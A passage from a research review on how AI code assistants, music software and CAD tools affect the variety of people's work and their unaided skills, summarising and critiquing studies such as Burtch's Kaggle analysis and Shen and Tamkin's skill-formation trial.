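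Participants took the survey in the same session, after a task of about six minutes, so the experiment doesn't show whether the new opinions lasted the day. The assistant used in the experiment was also deliberately extreme. Raters judged that 86% of its full-sentence suggestions supported the intended side. A milder slant in a commercial product might have less effect on each post, but users would encounter it far more often.

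A week later, researchers could ask all participants the same question again and have them write a new post unaided. A lasting shift wouldn't prove that anyone's judgment had suffered, since people can reasonably change their minds after reading good arguments. To test judgment, researchers could have participants rate strong and weak arguments from both sides. Participants who had used the assistant and whose judgment was intact would still give low ratings to weak arguments for the assistant's side, even if they now agreed with the conclusion.

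## Code completion and programming tools

The wording of a program, such as its variable names, can vary independently of the method it uses, so code is a good place to check which of the two becomes more alike when people share a tool. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) compared 61,565 Python programs posted for 285 contests on Kaggle, where entrants in each contest try to build the best predictive model from the same data. The programs date from 2019 to mid-2026, and ChatGPT was released roughly midway, in November 2022.

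### Choices left to the tool

Many of these programs set a random seed, a number that fixes the random steps so that anyone who reruns the program gets the same result. Almost any number works, but programmers have long favored 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among programs that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out to 91.9% by May 2026.

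Before the release, the share had been growing by 0.31 percentage points a month. Burtch puts the later growth at 0.92 points, but in the regression model behind that figure, 0.92 is the increase over the old rate, so the new rate would be about 1.23 points a month. That fits the data better, since 42 months at 0.92 would have brought the share to only 81%.

A shared seed does little harm, so comparing whole programs matters more. Burtch masked the seeds, deleted the comments and measured similarity in two ways. The first measure counts short strings of code, giving more weight to those found in few programs, and captures surface syntax such as names. The second uses an embedding from a model trained on code and is meant to capture the approach. In a check on artificial programs that combined five methods with five naming styles, the first measure placed programs with the same naming style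 closer together, and the second placed programs with the same method closer together.

Within contests, the average distance between programs fell in syntax, relative to its earlier trend, but showed no significant change in approach. Syntactic distance fell by 0.0017 a month, and the 95% confidence interval for the monthly change in approach distance runs from a fall of 0.0021 to a rise of 0.0006, so approach could have converged just as fast as syntax.

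Burtch's other measure, effective rank, shows a clearer difference between syntax and approach. It uses entropy to estimate the number of independent directions in which a contest's programs vary. For syntax, it fell by 0.16 a month relative to its trend, which adds up to nearly 7 directions over 42 months, from a base of about 33. For approach, it rose slightly, and the interval excludes a fall of more than about 0.02 a month.

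The convergence also appeared among contestants who had posted programs before ChatGPT's release, so it doesn't come only from newcomers who let a chatbot write everything. Variable names, data loading and plotting became more alike, while calls to machine-learning algorithms did not. The most unusual programs stayed about as unusual as before, whereas AI help with stories seems to have removed some of the outliers.

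Burtch argues that programmers tell the assistant which algorithm they want but don't mention the seed or the variable names. The choices they make themselves stay varied, while the model fills in the rest with its defaults. The essays in Padmakumar and He's study fit this account, because the writers' own phrases stayed varied while the model's text was repetitive.

Burtch didn't see anyone's prompts, though, so the explanation is an inference from which parts of the code converged. There is also weak evidence that approaches converge where people use AI more. Burtch roughly estimated AI use in each contest with a classifier that recognizes AI-written comments. Where estimated use was ten percentage points higher, syntactic distance was 0.017 lower and distance in approach was 0.009 lower (p = 0.028), although effective rank for approach didn't change significantly.

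Kaggle also rewards people for finding something their rivals missed, and people write more varied text when they are rewarded for being different. A programmer who only wants a bug fixed may let the tool choose the method as well as the variable names. *Tracing Prompt-Level Trajectories to Understand Student Learning with AI in Programming Education* (2026) describes something like this in a programming assignment, where more than 80% of the students handed in AI-generated code with little or no change. Their solutions were very similar, partly because the assignment supplied a code skeleton and detailed requirements.

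Similarity among programs can be harmful even when each program is sound. Kaggle ranks entries on a public leaderboard during a contest and on a private one, which uses different data, at the end. In contests with more similar programs, scores fell further from the public leaderboard to the private one. Burtch treats this as a correlation, but it is what one would expect if many entrants had overlooked the same things.

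### Similarity within software projects

Marchezan, Lefeuvre and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?*, found no general rise in code similarity. They studied 25 Java and 25 Python open-source projects that eventually adopted coding agents (AI systems that edit and test code on their own). In each project, they compared functions (named blocks of code that do one job) from 2021, 2024 and 2026. They used two embedding models to measure similarity in meaning and a separate score to measure similarity in syntax. The table gives the median across all pairs of functions.

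| Measure | Language | 2021 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning (CodeBERT) | Java | 0.326 | 0.282 | 0.324 |
| Meaning (CodeBERT) | Python | 0.328 | 0.290 | 0.392 |
| Meaning (CodeT5) | Java | 0.535 | 0.472 | 0.506 |
| Meaning (CodeT5) | Python | 0.494 | 0.448 | 0.544 |
| Syntax (CodeBLEU*) | Java | 0.225 | 0.188 | 0.212 |
| Syntax (CodeBLEU*) | Python | 0.139 | 0.146 | 0.151 |

The Python medians for 2021 and 2026 suggest that code became more alike, while the Java medians suggest the opposite. Large projects dominate these medians because they contribute more pairs. When each project counts equally, the only significant changes are in Java, where similarity in syntax and on CodeT5 was lower in both later years than in 2021. Similarity on CodeBERT, which is meant to measure much the same thing as CodeT5, did not change significantly in either language.

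How the researchers selected functions could explain some of the fall in similarity in Java. The 2021 set contains all the functions in a project, about 20,000 on average, while the later sets contain only functions added since the previous snapshot, about 2,000 each. Marchezan and colleagues paired each function with its 20 nearest neighbors. The 20 closest matches among 20,000 functions will usually be closer than the 20 closest among 2,000, so similarity would tend to fall even if programmers hadn't changed how they write. The 2024 and 2026 sets are about the same size, which makes them easier to compare. Between those years, Java barely changed on the measures that had shown a fall, and Python's rise in syntactic similarity was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.063).

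The study doesn't really contradict the Kaggle results, because it made a different comparison. Burtch compared different people's solutions to the same problem, which is close to group range, while Marchezan and colleagues compared functions that mostly do different jobs within one project. If fifty projects all moved toward the same house style, the functions within each could still differ from one another as much as before.

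### What programmers report

Programmers also describe changes in how they work that don't show in the finished code. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (Mali, Leinonen and Edwards, 2026), 48 programmers rated 26 activities and experiences twice, once for work with AI and once for work without it. They reported that with AI they broke down problems less, searched documentation less, used a debugger (a tool for running code step by step to find faults) less and talked less with colleagues about technical problems. They also felt they had less control over the design. Their ratings for writing and fixing code differed little.

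The differences were larger among people with at least five years of experience. They may have more old habits to lose, but some may also have been remembering how they worked years ago. Everyone rated both conditions side by side, which could have encouraged them to exaggerate the contrast. The survey also doesn't show whether these programmers break down problems less when they work alone.

In *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*, Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026) report a May 2025 survey of 57 employees at one technology company. More than 65% said the AI coding assistant had replaced Google Search, and the next most common answers were the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow and then ordinary code completion. A Stack Overflow page often shows several competing answers with comments on each, while Mali and colleagues note that code-generating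 models often give a single solution. The switch may therefore give programmers less practice at comparing options. Many of the employees kept only a quarter to a half of the code the assistant generated, so they were still making choices. The assistant may still have shaped much of the result, as a writing tool did for the writers Agarwal and colleagues studied.

### Learning a new library

If programmers skip the documentation and the debugger, they may learn less from the job. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in a randomized trial run through a fellowship program at the AI company Anthropic. The 52 participants used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with it. All could search the web, and half also had a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that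 could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points (the paper gives it as 17%). The gap was 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010), but with 26 people per group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster, partly because some spent several minutes writing questions to it.

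The gap was largest on the questions about finding errors. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without the assistant ran into more errors (a median of three, compared with one in the other group) and had to fix them. The breakdown by question type wasn't part of the preregistered plan, so it needs confirming. The questions about finding errors are the part of the trial most relevant to judgment, because a programmer who can't see what is wrong with a suggested line has no good reason to reject it.

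Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the people who had the assistant into six patterns of use.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
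| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, and the other twelve about 33%. The group without the assistant must have averaged roughly 66%, so the people who asked for explanations did about as well as those who had no assistant. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who already understood the subject better may have been more likely to ask about concepts. Comparing the better half of one group with the whole of another also favors that half, and the average for the best pattern comes from only two people.

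In Kumar and colleagues' study, participants coached with fixed text did worse afterward. Shen and Tamkin's participants asked their own questions when they were stuck, which could explain the difference between the two studies' results. Testing this would require a trial that assigns people to each kind of help.

People who retyped the assistant's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it. So a tool that merely makes code slower to accept may not help anyone learn it.

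The trial used a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses with code completion, where the programmer doesn't have to write a question, but they didn't test it. They gave the quiz straight after the task and left out code writing, so a low score shows that someone hadn't understood Trio that day, not that their programming had become worse.

Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies showed that a withdrawal test can be hard to enforce. In the first pilot, 35% of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway, and explicit warnings in the second lowered this only to about 25%. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. For the classroom study in *Between Tool and Trouble*, Rojas-Galeano (2025) took the computers offline and had students put their phones face down on the desk.

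### Coding later without the generator

In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), Kazemitabaar and colleagues tested what learners could do a week after training, which a same-day quiz can't show. The 69 learners, aged 10 to 17, had never programmed in a text language. They worked through 45 Python tasks over seven training sessions, and 33 of them could use a code generator based on OpenAI's Codex model. Those 33 averaged 80% for correctness on the code-writing tasks, compared with 44% in the control group.

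The next day, without the generator, the two groups scored about the same, at 61% and 63%. A week later, the former generator users averaged 59% and the control group 50%, but the difference wasn't significant. The former users made more errors per writing task in that test, though the control group skipped more tasks. So the generator's large advantage disappeared when it was withdrawn, but the learners were no worse off for having used it.

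The study's design may explain this result. After each task in which learners could generate code, they had to modify a working program by hand. This resembles the reduced feedback that helped learners in Winstein and Schmidt's movement experiment. Instructors also gave the learners individual feedback. An ordinary code editor provides neither the required manual practice nor the instructor feedback, so the result is better evidence about a well-designed course than about leaving completion switched on all the time.

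Learners who started with a better grasp of programming concepts gained the most. A week after training, those in the generator group scored 86% on writing tasks, compared with 63% for similar learners in the control group. Among those who started with a weaker grasp, the generator group scored 34% and the control group 36%. Each subgroup had at most 18 people, and the researchers made many comparisons, so the pattern is only suggestive. Perhaps a learner who already understands loops can study a generated loop to see how to write one in Python, while a learner who doesn't can only submit the code.

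Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, found a lasting memory disadvantage for students who used ChatGPT. They gave 55 computer science students three tasks in C, with either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group submitted better code (89% against 69%) but recalled less about the tasks and their solutions, both immediately (41% against 53%) and 48 hours later (39% against 52%). The two groups forgot at about the same rate, so the ChatGPT users had taken in less to begin with. They also credited themselves with 45% of their code, compared with 81% in the other group. It makes sense that people remember less about code they didn't write, but the recall test doesn't show whether these students could have written it themselves.

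Tests of ability show no clear loss on average. In *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity*, Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026) combined ten studies of programming courses with 1,069 participants. Students who had learned with AI scored about the same as those who hadn't when the exam barred AI (−0.06 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.36 to 0.24), and 0.76 standard deviations higher when the exam allowed it. A teacher who lets students use the tool during the exam could easily mistake its contribution for learning. The near-zero average could hide harm to some students and benefit to others, because results varied widely between studies and only four of the ten were experiments.

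Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, studied 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for practice and contests in competitive programming. The data don't record who used AI, so Yao treated a pattern of solving more problems on the first attempt, with fewer quick retries, as a sign of AI use. After ChatGPT's release, ordinary users who showed this pattern more strongly improved more slowly, by about 18 rating points per standard deviation, or 6% of the average gain. Users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI showed no significant slowdown. Among recent entrants to one of those contests, a stronger shift toward the pattern went with better team scores, though this result narrowly missed significance.

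Yao interprets this to mean that some people use AI to replace practice and others use it to support practice, and that only the second group gets through the qualifying rounds. This is plausible and fits the patterns in Shen and Tamkin's trial. But people who pick easy problems will also succeed on the first attempt and improve slowly, even without AI. The shift in practice habits didn't closely match the release dates of GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT, which is another reason to doubt that this pattern always indicates AI use.

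These trials mostly concern people learning something new, not experienced programmers slowly losing a skill. Yao cites mixed evidence from other jobs. After hospitals introduced AI-assisted colonoscopy, doctors working without the AI found precancerous growths in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%, perhaps because they had stopped practicing the search. But call-center workers who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it, perhaps because they had learned good answers from its suggestions. Programmers could lose or gain skill, depending on whether they read the suggestions they accept.

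### Blocks, formatters and compilers

Block-based editors such as Scratch help beginners by constraining how they build programs. The blocks fit together only in ways the language allows, so learners can't leave out a bracket or misspell a command. If learners came to depend on this help, they should struggle when they had to type code themselves.

In a study published in 2019, Weintrop and Wilensky tested the move from block-based to text-based programming in a high school. Students spent five weeks in either a block-based or a text-based environment, then all learned Java, a text language used by professionals. The students who had used blocks were ahead after the first five weeks, but after ten weeks of Java the two groups performed about equally well. The study wasn't randomized, and a test after ten weeks could miss difficulties in the first two. Still, the result counts against the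 idea that the constraints of block-based programming do lasting damage, and it suggests that the early advantage doesn't last.

Kazemitabaar and colleagues' data also suggest that what people learn in block-based programming helps them in text-based programming. They tested learners' starting knowledge in Scratch, and those who did well later wrote much better Python, with or without the code generator. This could reflect general ability rather than transfer from Scratch.

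Professional tools constrain code too. An automatic formatter works like a silent spelling corrector, rearranging spacing and line breaks when the programmer saves a file. A linter marks code that looks faulty or breaks a convention, and a strict compiler will not build a program that contains certain mistakes. Programmers get practice from compiler errors and from linters that only mark problems, because they have to make the repairs themselves.

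By that reasoning, a programmer who moves to a plain editor should keep the habits a linter taught, but may have few layout habits if a formatter always handled layout. This is an extrapolation from research on feedback and practice. A classroom trial like the one suggested for spelling correction could test it by comparing a formatter, a linter and a plain editor. Many teams want identical layout anyway, so untidy spacing would matter much less than repeating the mistakes a compiler used to catch.

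### The range of unaided code

The three experiments that directly tested people measured their knowledge and skill. Shen and Tamkin scored a quiz, Bergh and Vassar scored recall, and Kazemitabaar and colleagues graded whether programs worked. None reported how varied people's unaided programs were. Burtch did measure variety, but in programs that people could write with any tool they liked. These studies therefore can't show whether code completion narrows the range of code people write unaided.

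Existing data could give a first answer. In Kazemitabaar and colleagues' study, learners wrote programs for five tasks the day after training and for a similar set a week later, all without the generator, and the software recorded every edit. Applying Burtch's two measures to these programs could show whether learners who had used the generator wrote more alike than the control group, in syntax or in approach. But simple exercises leave little room for different methods, so a new study would need problems with several good solutions.

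A difference in syntax alone would be minor. If former Copilot users type 42 as the seed out of habit, their programs work just as well, and the convention is older than the assistants. It would be more serious if they all used the assistant's usual algorithm on data that needed a different one. The new study should therefore include a problem where the usual algorithm is a poor choice, and record whether former users notice.

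## Music tools

Music has some of the best experiments on constraint-based help, because researchers can build an instrument that offers almost no choices and watch what musicians do with it. But those experiments only cover the time when the constraint is in place. The closest thing to a test of what happens when help is removed comes from singers and violinists who practiced with a pitch display and then had to manage without it.

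### Instruments with almost no options

In *Style and Constraint in Electronic Musical Instruments* (2010), Gurevich, Stapleton and Marquez-Borbon gave nine music students a plain box with one button. The box played a tone of fixed pitch and volume for as long as the student held the button down. After a week of practice, each student performed a solo of up to two minutes and gave an interview.

The researchers sorted the notes and silences into short (under a second), medium (one to three seconds) and long. There were seven possible combinations of note lengths and seven of silence lengths, making 49 possible styles. The nine students used seven different styles, so few of them played alike. But those seven styles included only three of the note combinations and three of the silence combinations. The sorting partly explains this narrow range, because a performance with even one short note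 and one short silence can fit only 16 of the 49 styles.

Students also found techniques that the box wasn't built for. Five muffled the speaker with a hand, and others tapped the case or half-pressed the button to make the circuit crackle. One student used seven ways of playing and another used only one, yet both felt they hadn't exhausted the instrument's possibilities in a week. Some gave up exploring early, including one who said the box had just "that one sound it makes and the one way to trigger it".

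Gurevich and colleagues conclude that variety arose both despite the constraint and because of it. They did not test whether the constraint contributed to the variety, because nobody in the study had a less constrained instrument.

Zappi and McPherson (2014) made that comparison in *Dimensionality and Appropriation in Digital Musical Instrument Design*. They gave ten musicians wooden cubes with a touch pad and a speaker. The player could alter the tone of every cube by pressing harder. On five of the cubes, the player could also change the pitch by touching a different part of the pad, over a range of about four semitones (a semitone is the step from one piano key to the next). The musicians practiced at home for two weeks, performed for the researchers, and then performed for an audience about two weeks later.

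Zappi and McPherson listed 19 techniques and musical effects that the designers hadn't planned, such as rubbing the sides of the box or putting objects on the speaker. As a group, the musicians without pitch control used 17 of them, while those with it used 11. One player found that licking the pad kept a note sounding, which freed both hands to drum on the box.

The proposed explanation is that pitch control encouraged the musicians to play melodies but gave them only a few notes, so they became preoccupied with the notes they lacked. Four of the five musicians with pitch control asked for a wider pitch range, whereas only one of the five without it asked for different notes. The musicians with pitch control were also more convinced that they had found everything the cube could do.

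Each total covers five people, so one adventurous player could account for much of the gap. *Hackable Instruments* (2018), a later paper about the same cubes, acknowledges that it is hard to draw firm conclusions from ten players. It also limits the claim to musicians who already like to experiment.

The example of the musicians who muffled speakers and licked touch pads doesn't show that a scale lock makes people more inventive, because those musicians could hear that their instruments were limited. A player with a scale lock still has seven notes in each octave and never hears the notes the lock replaced, so they may not notice a problem to work around.

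In *Rich gesture, reduced control*, Jack, Stockman and McPherson (2017) found that ten professional percussionists narrowed their range of techniques within an hour of playing an instrument made of eight ceramic tiles. Each tile triggered a recorded sound. Hitting the tile harder made the sound louder, but nothing else about the stroke changed it. The table gives the number of percussionists who used each technique more than once.

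| Technique | Effect on the sound | First 15 minutes | Last 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingertips | Plays the note | 10 | 10 |
| Fingernails | Same note as fingertips | 9 | 1 |
| Flat-hand slap | Same note as fingertips | 6 | 2 |
| Damping the tile | None | 6 | 0 |
| Scratching the tile | None | 4 | 0 |
| One-handed roll on a tile | Works as a roll | 10 | 3 |
| Strumming with straight fingers | Works as a strum | 6 | 0 |

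Jack and colleagues call the tiles' sensors a bottleneck because players start with a wide range of movements, discover that most make no difference, and keep the ones that do. This could explain why players used their fingernails and damping less, but rolls and strums also became rarer, even though they worked well. A likely reason is that the task changed, since people generally try more things when they are exploring. In the first 15 minutes the percussionists improvised freely to try out the instrument, and in the last 15 they gave structured rhythmic performances that used its best features.

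The results conflict less than they seem to. The players of the button box and the cubes had at least a week alone with their instruments, and Jack and colleagues expect that percussionists would also invent new techniques for the tiles with more time. Giving up palm strokes is also good judgment when a tile makes the same sound for a palm as for a fingertip. The change in technique would matter if the same percussionist then used fewer palm strokes on a conga, but none of the three studies followed the musicians back to their other instruments, so we don't know whether the inventiveness or the narrowing carried over.

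### Defaults in music software

Thor Magnusson, who studies and designs digital instruments, argued in *Of Epistemic Tools* (2009) that such instruments contain a music theory. A programmer has to decide what counts as a note, a scale or a beat before anyone can play, and every player works with those decisions, whereas a violinist can stop a string anywhere along its length. According to Zappi and McPherson, Magnusson has also observed that musicians tend to explore a new instrument's constraints instead of keeping to the uses its designer intended. This suggests that the built-in theory steers people most when they don't notice it.

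Much of today's music is made in a digital audio workstation, a program for recording, editing and arranging sound. In *Supporting pro-amateur composers using digital audio workstations*, Clarke (2019) traces the standard layout to 1980s recording studios. The main screen imitates a multitrack tape recorder, with one horizontal strip per instrument. Cubase introduced a graphical version of this in 1989, and its competitors soon copied it. They also adopted the piano roll, a chart of notes with pitch on one axis and time on the other. Because these programs share so much, composers who switch between them will meet many of the same defaults.

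The time grid is the most widespread of these tools. New projects commonly open at 120 beats per minute with four beats to the bar, and the screen divides each beat into equal parts. Quantization moves every recorded note to the nearest grid line. At that tempo, a beat lasts 500 milliseconds, and a jazz pianist playing a swung pair of notes places the second one about 333 milliseconds into the beat. If the grid is set to half-beats, quantization pulls that note back to 250 milliseconds and the swing disappears. Most programs have a swing setting that prevents this, but the user has to know about it. When the program quantizes during recording, it corrects timing the way a scale lock corrects pitch, and the player hears only the corrected version on playback.

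Loops and presets are closer to suggestions. A loop is a short recorded phrase that the composer can repeat and combine with others, and a preset is a ready-made group of settings for a synthesizer or an effect. *LoopLens* (Long, Kobayashi and Tateno, 2026) describes how Ableton Live 12 and Logic Pro let users search for loops by tag and hear them at the project's tempo. A loop that would clash at its original speed fits immediately, so the composer has less reason to question the tempo.

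Clarke watched four composers work in their usual surroundings. All were "pro-amateurs", who are much more skilled than hobbyists but don't make music full time. They saved time and effort through what Clarke calls habituation, limited exploration and self-constraining. So composers also restrict their own options, and someone who always opens the same preset may have good reasons for it. Clarke's review of earlier research found signs that the design of composition software may constrain creativity. But watching people use a program can't show how much it influences them and how much they are following habits they already had.

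### Singing and playing without the pitch display

Many singing apps draw a line on the screen that shows whether the singer is above or below the target note. If the guidance hypothesis applies, singers who practice this way should do well with the line and badly without it. The trials have produced conflicting results on both points.

In a 2006 thesis, *Does real-time visual feedback improve pitch accuracy in singing?*, Wilson randomly assigned singers of all levels to one of two pitch displays or to a screen that didn't respond to their voice, and gave everyone an hour of training. Reading the display seemed to interfere with their singing while it was on, but both feedback groups were markedly more accurate in the test afterward than at the start. According to *Effects of Visual and Auditory Feedback in Violin and Singing Voice* (Blanco, Tassani and Ramirez, 2021), a 2008 study by Wilson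 and colleagues found that beginners benefited more than advanced singers, and that singers again tended to do worse while the display was on. The 2008 study is part of the same line of research as the thesis, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Blanco and colleagues also report that Paney and Tharp found the opposite pattern over ten weeks of training. The group with the display tended to sing better than the control group while using it, though the difference wasn't significant. After the display was removed, the group's accuracy fell to about the control group's level. Blanco and colleagues raise the possibility that such feedback creates dependence.

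The drop is consistent with dependence, but the final scores suggest that the display did no lasting harm. If it had kept singers from learning to hear their own mistakes, they should have finished behind the control group, but they finished level with it. The control group also got feedback, because everyone saw a score after each attempt. Ten weeks of practice with scores may have taught people most of what the display could. The young programmers in Kazemitabaar and colleagues' study also lost their lead when the code generator was removed, but they didn't fall behind.

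The more favorable results come from much shorter training. Berglin and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of visual and auditory feedback on adult poor-pitch remediation*, randomly assigned people to 20 minutes of one of three activities. One group practiced with a display and could also hear how its pitch compared with the target. Another practiced hearing only its own voice, and a control group imitated speech from a foreign-language recording. All the groups improved on a standard singing test, but only the first group's training had a significant effect, mostly on four-note melodies. Because that group also had extra sound, the experiment doesn't show how much the display contributed.

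Blanco and colleagues asked 47 people with no musical experience to listen to an electronic tone and try to match it, both with their voice and by finding the note on a violin string. Fifteen could see on a screen how far off they were. Seventeen could hear the target note sung by a human voice or played on a violin, and the other 15 could only replay the tone. At the start, the beginners missed by an average of 271 cents (hundredths of a semitone) with the voice and 150 on the violin.

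Right after getting help with a note, the screen group was off by only about 20 cents when singing and 15 on the violin, as accurate as the expert violinists who did the same task. After a five-minute rest, everyone tried the same five notes in a new order without help. Compared with the start, the screen group's error was still 105 cents smaller when singing and 81 cents smaller on the violin. People who had heard the recordings played about 24 cents closer to the target than at the start and sang about 11 cents further away, but neither change was significant.

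The screen group's lasting gain looks more modest when measured by correct notes, meaning those within 50 cents of the target. Beginners initially averaged about one correct note out of five. The screen group got 4.4 correct just after receiving help, but its final test score was only 0.9 notes above its starting score. If it started near the beginners' average, it kept roughly a quarter of its initial gain.

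Just after hearing a human voice, the group with recordings sang 4.3 notes correctly, nearly the same as the screen group, but they kept almost none of the improvement. Copying the voice helped them sing the right note but didn't teach them how to find it again. The screen showed people how sharp or flat they were and left them to correct it. A scale lock does neither, so I expect it to teach less than a pitch display.

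Only one of these studies used anything like a scale lock. Pardue and McPherson (2019), in *Real-Time Aural and Visual Feedback for Improving Violin Intonation*, developed a system that played violinists' notes back to them, corrected to the nearest note in the chosen key. According to Blanco and colleagues, beginners tried the corrected sound, a visual display, both together and neither during four lessons, and the researchers found no significant difference in intonation. Some beginners complained that the corrected sound didn't tell them whether they were sharp or flat. However, the researchers measured intonation only during the lessons, and everyone tried every version, so the study can't show how the correction affected later playing.

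All of these trials measured accuracy, and the singers and violinists did not choose which notes to produce. Hearing that a note is flat is a small part of musical judgment. A pitch display is meant to make everyone sing a given melody more alike, and it could do so without affecting the melodies they would make up themselves.

### Suggestions for composers

Studies of suggestion-based help do let people compose, but their evidence comes mainly from interviews. In *Supporting Creative Ownership through Deep Learning-Based Music Variation* (Krol, Llano and McCormack, 2025), eight practicing musicians spent four weeks writing a song with the program Rhapsody Refiner. The musician uploads a phrase of music and chooses what may change, such as the pitches or the loudness. The program then hides some notes at random, and a model trained on musical notes predicts replacements.

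The musicians seldom liked a whole variation. They picked out what they called moments, short passages they wouldn't have thought of, and worked these into their own songs. One said the program was also useful for "showing me what I don't like". Sifting output this way is practice at judging. Krol and colleagues argue that imperfect suggestions are an advantage because the musician has to stay active.

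Most participants didn't think they could become too reliant on the program, since it gave them only fragments. That is plausible, but they were making a prediction, and they had been recruited through the laboratory's own contacts. People can also miss a tool's influence, as nearly everyone did when Yakura and colleagues' chatbot changed their choice of words. Nobody compared songs the musicians wrote without the program before the four weeks with songs they wrote without it afterward.

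*Exploring the Collaborative Co-Creation Process with AI* (Fu, Newman and colleagues, 2025) studied beginners using more powerful tools, some of which could generate a whole song in about 30 seconds. Twenty undergraduates, most with little or no experience of music production, took a ten-week course in which each team released three tracks. The researchers reviewed the coursework and interviewed nine students.

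None of the nine described a separate stage of learning about music before they started generating it. As a result, they didn't know what to listen for when they later had to choose among dozens of versions. One student recalled that at first "every idea was like a good idea", until the team noticed that its song had become cluttered. The same student warned that AI can make people discard their own ideas that would have been good with more work. Fu and colleagues connect this with fixation. Another student liked the fifth version of a beat so much that the team never listened to the sixth.

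The course may still have improved the students' judgment. They became more aware of the AI's weaknesses and often planned to rely more on themselves next time. One said they would probably never have made a song without the AI, so that student might have had no unaided song to compare. The researchers had no comparison class that worked without AI, and beginners with a deadline might also struggle to choose between their own ideas. The researchers also didn't test what the students could compose alone afterward.

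Long and colleagues had 16 employees of one company build two pieces of music each from a library of 331 loops, one to suit a photograph of a concert and the other to capture the feel of a reference track. The researchers embedded the pieces using four audio models and compared each piece with the group's average. The mean similarity was above 0.74 for the pieces based on the track and above 0.80 for those based on the photograph. The researchers attribute the similarity mainly to the small library, whose loops had a similar style.

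These scores exaggerate how alike the pieces were, because each piece is part of the average it is compared with. For 16 pieces, a similarity of 0.80 to the average corresponds to about 0.62 between pairs of pieces. As with text, the scores also depend on the embedding model. The pieces' average similarity to the reference track was 0.71 with one model and 0.98 with another. The study had no group that used a larger library or composed from scratch, so it can't show how much the loops reduced the group range.

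The study is more informative about how people search. The seven novices took a median of 243 seconds to get from hearing their first loop to placing one in their piece, while the more experienced participants took 39. The experienced group narrowed its searches with filters and was the only one to filter by key. Novices listened to far more loops, partly because they didn't know the words for what they wanted. So in this study a narrow search was often a sign of expertise, and a designer who counted the loops people tried could easily take a high count as a sign of creativity when it came from confusion.

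The tool's defaults narrowed the search in less helpful ways. A button labeled "Find Similar" suggested the ten loops most like the current one, along with ten very different ones. Because similarity runs both ways, people who kept following the similar suggestions could end up back at loops they had already seen. One participant reopened a list and remarked, "This is where I was." The grid also influenced which loops seemed usable. Participants rejected loops that lasted an odd number of bars or didn't fill exactly four, because they couldn't trim them. One person hid the abrupt end of a loop by layering the start of another over it.

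Long and colleagues ask whether AI help of this kind might keep novices from developing their own search vocabulary and aesthetic judgment. Their participants used the tool for less than an hour, which is too short a time to test this.

### Music composed alone

No published study appears to have measured how varied people's music is when they compose on their own after using a scale lock, a loop library or an AI composing tool. The best available evidence is indirect. The singing trials suggest that people may lose some accuracy when the help stops but don't end up worse than those who practiced without it. The interviews suggest that experienced musicians are more selective about a tool's suggestions than beginners are.

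Such a study would be relatively easy to run, because music software can save a performance as a list of notes with exact pitches and times. Researchers could count the notes outside the main scale, measure how far each note falls from the grid and record how many bars each phrase lasts. Each measure corresponds to a particular default, so researchers could help distinguish the effect of one default from a general loss of adventurousness. If students who had used a scale lock but not quantization later played fewer notes outside the scale, but their timing was as free as everyone else's, the lock would be the more likely cause.

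The students should also make up some tunes by humming. If a student's keyboard tunes stay in C major but the hummed ones don't keep to one key, the student has probably picked up a finger habit, which a few weeks on another instrument might undo. If the hummed tunes also stay in one key, the lock may have changed what the student imagines before playing.

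## Design software

Designers can also work with a pencil, so researchers can compare how people design with and without software. Most have used this comparison to study how people design while they have a tool. The evidence on how they design after they stop using it consists of a few remarks from experienced designers.

### Computer-aided design

Engineers use computer-aided design (CAD) software to build precise digital models of parts and products. In many 3D programs the parts of a model depend on one another, so changing one dimension can change the rest. CAD partly constrains engineers, because it makes some shapes much easier to build than others and some changes very laborious.

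*Impact of CAD tools on creative problem solving in engineering design* (Robertson and Radcliffe, 2009) begins with a case study of six engineers developing an experimental rocket engine. One of the two researchers worked on the team for two long periods. CAD helped the engineers picture and explain their ideas, but it also seemed to limit those ideas in three ways.

When time was short, the engineers drifted toward whatever was easiest to model, even if another design would have met the requirements better. Robertson and Radcliffe call this circumscribed thinking. It also took an opposite form, in which skilled users made parts more elaborate than necessary because the software let them. The team also showed premature fixation. As the models filled up with detail, the team resisted ideas that would mean rebuilding them, even ones that would have solved several problems at once. Long hours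 of drafting and dealing with software bugs also seemed to distract people from coming up with ideas, which the researchers call bounded ideation. Ideas came most readily in small meetings away from the computers.

This kind of premature fixation differs from what Jansson and Smith found with their example sketches. The rocket engineers could think of a better design but didn't want to rebuild their model. That reluctance should disappear when they start a new project on paper, because there is no model to rebuild.

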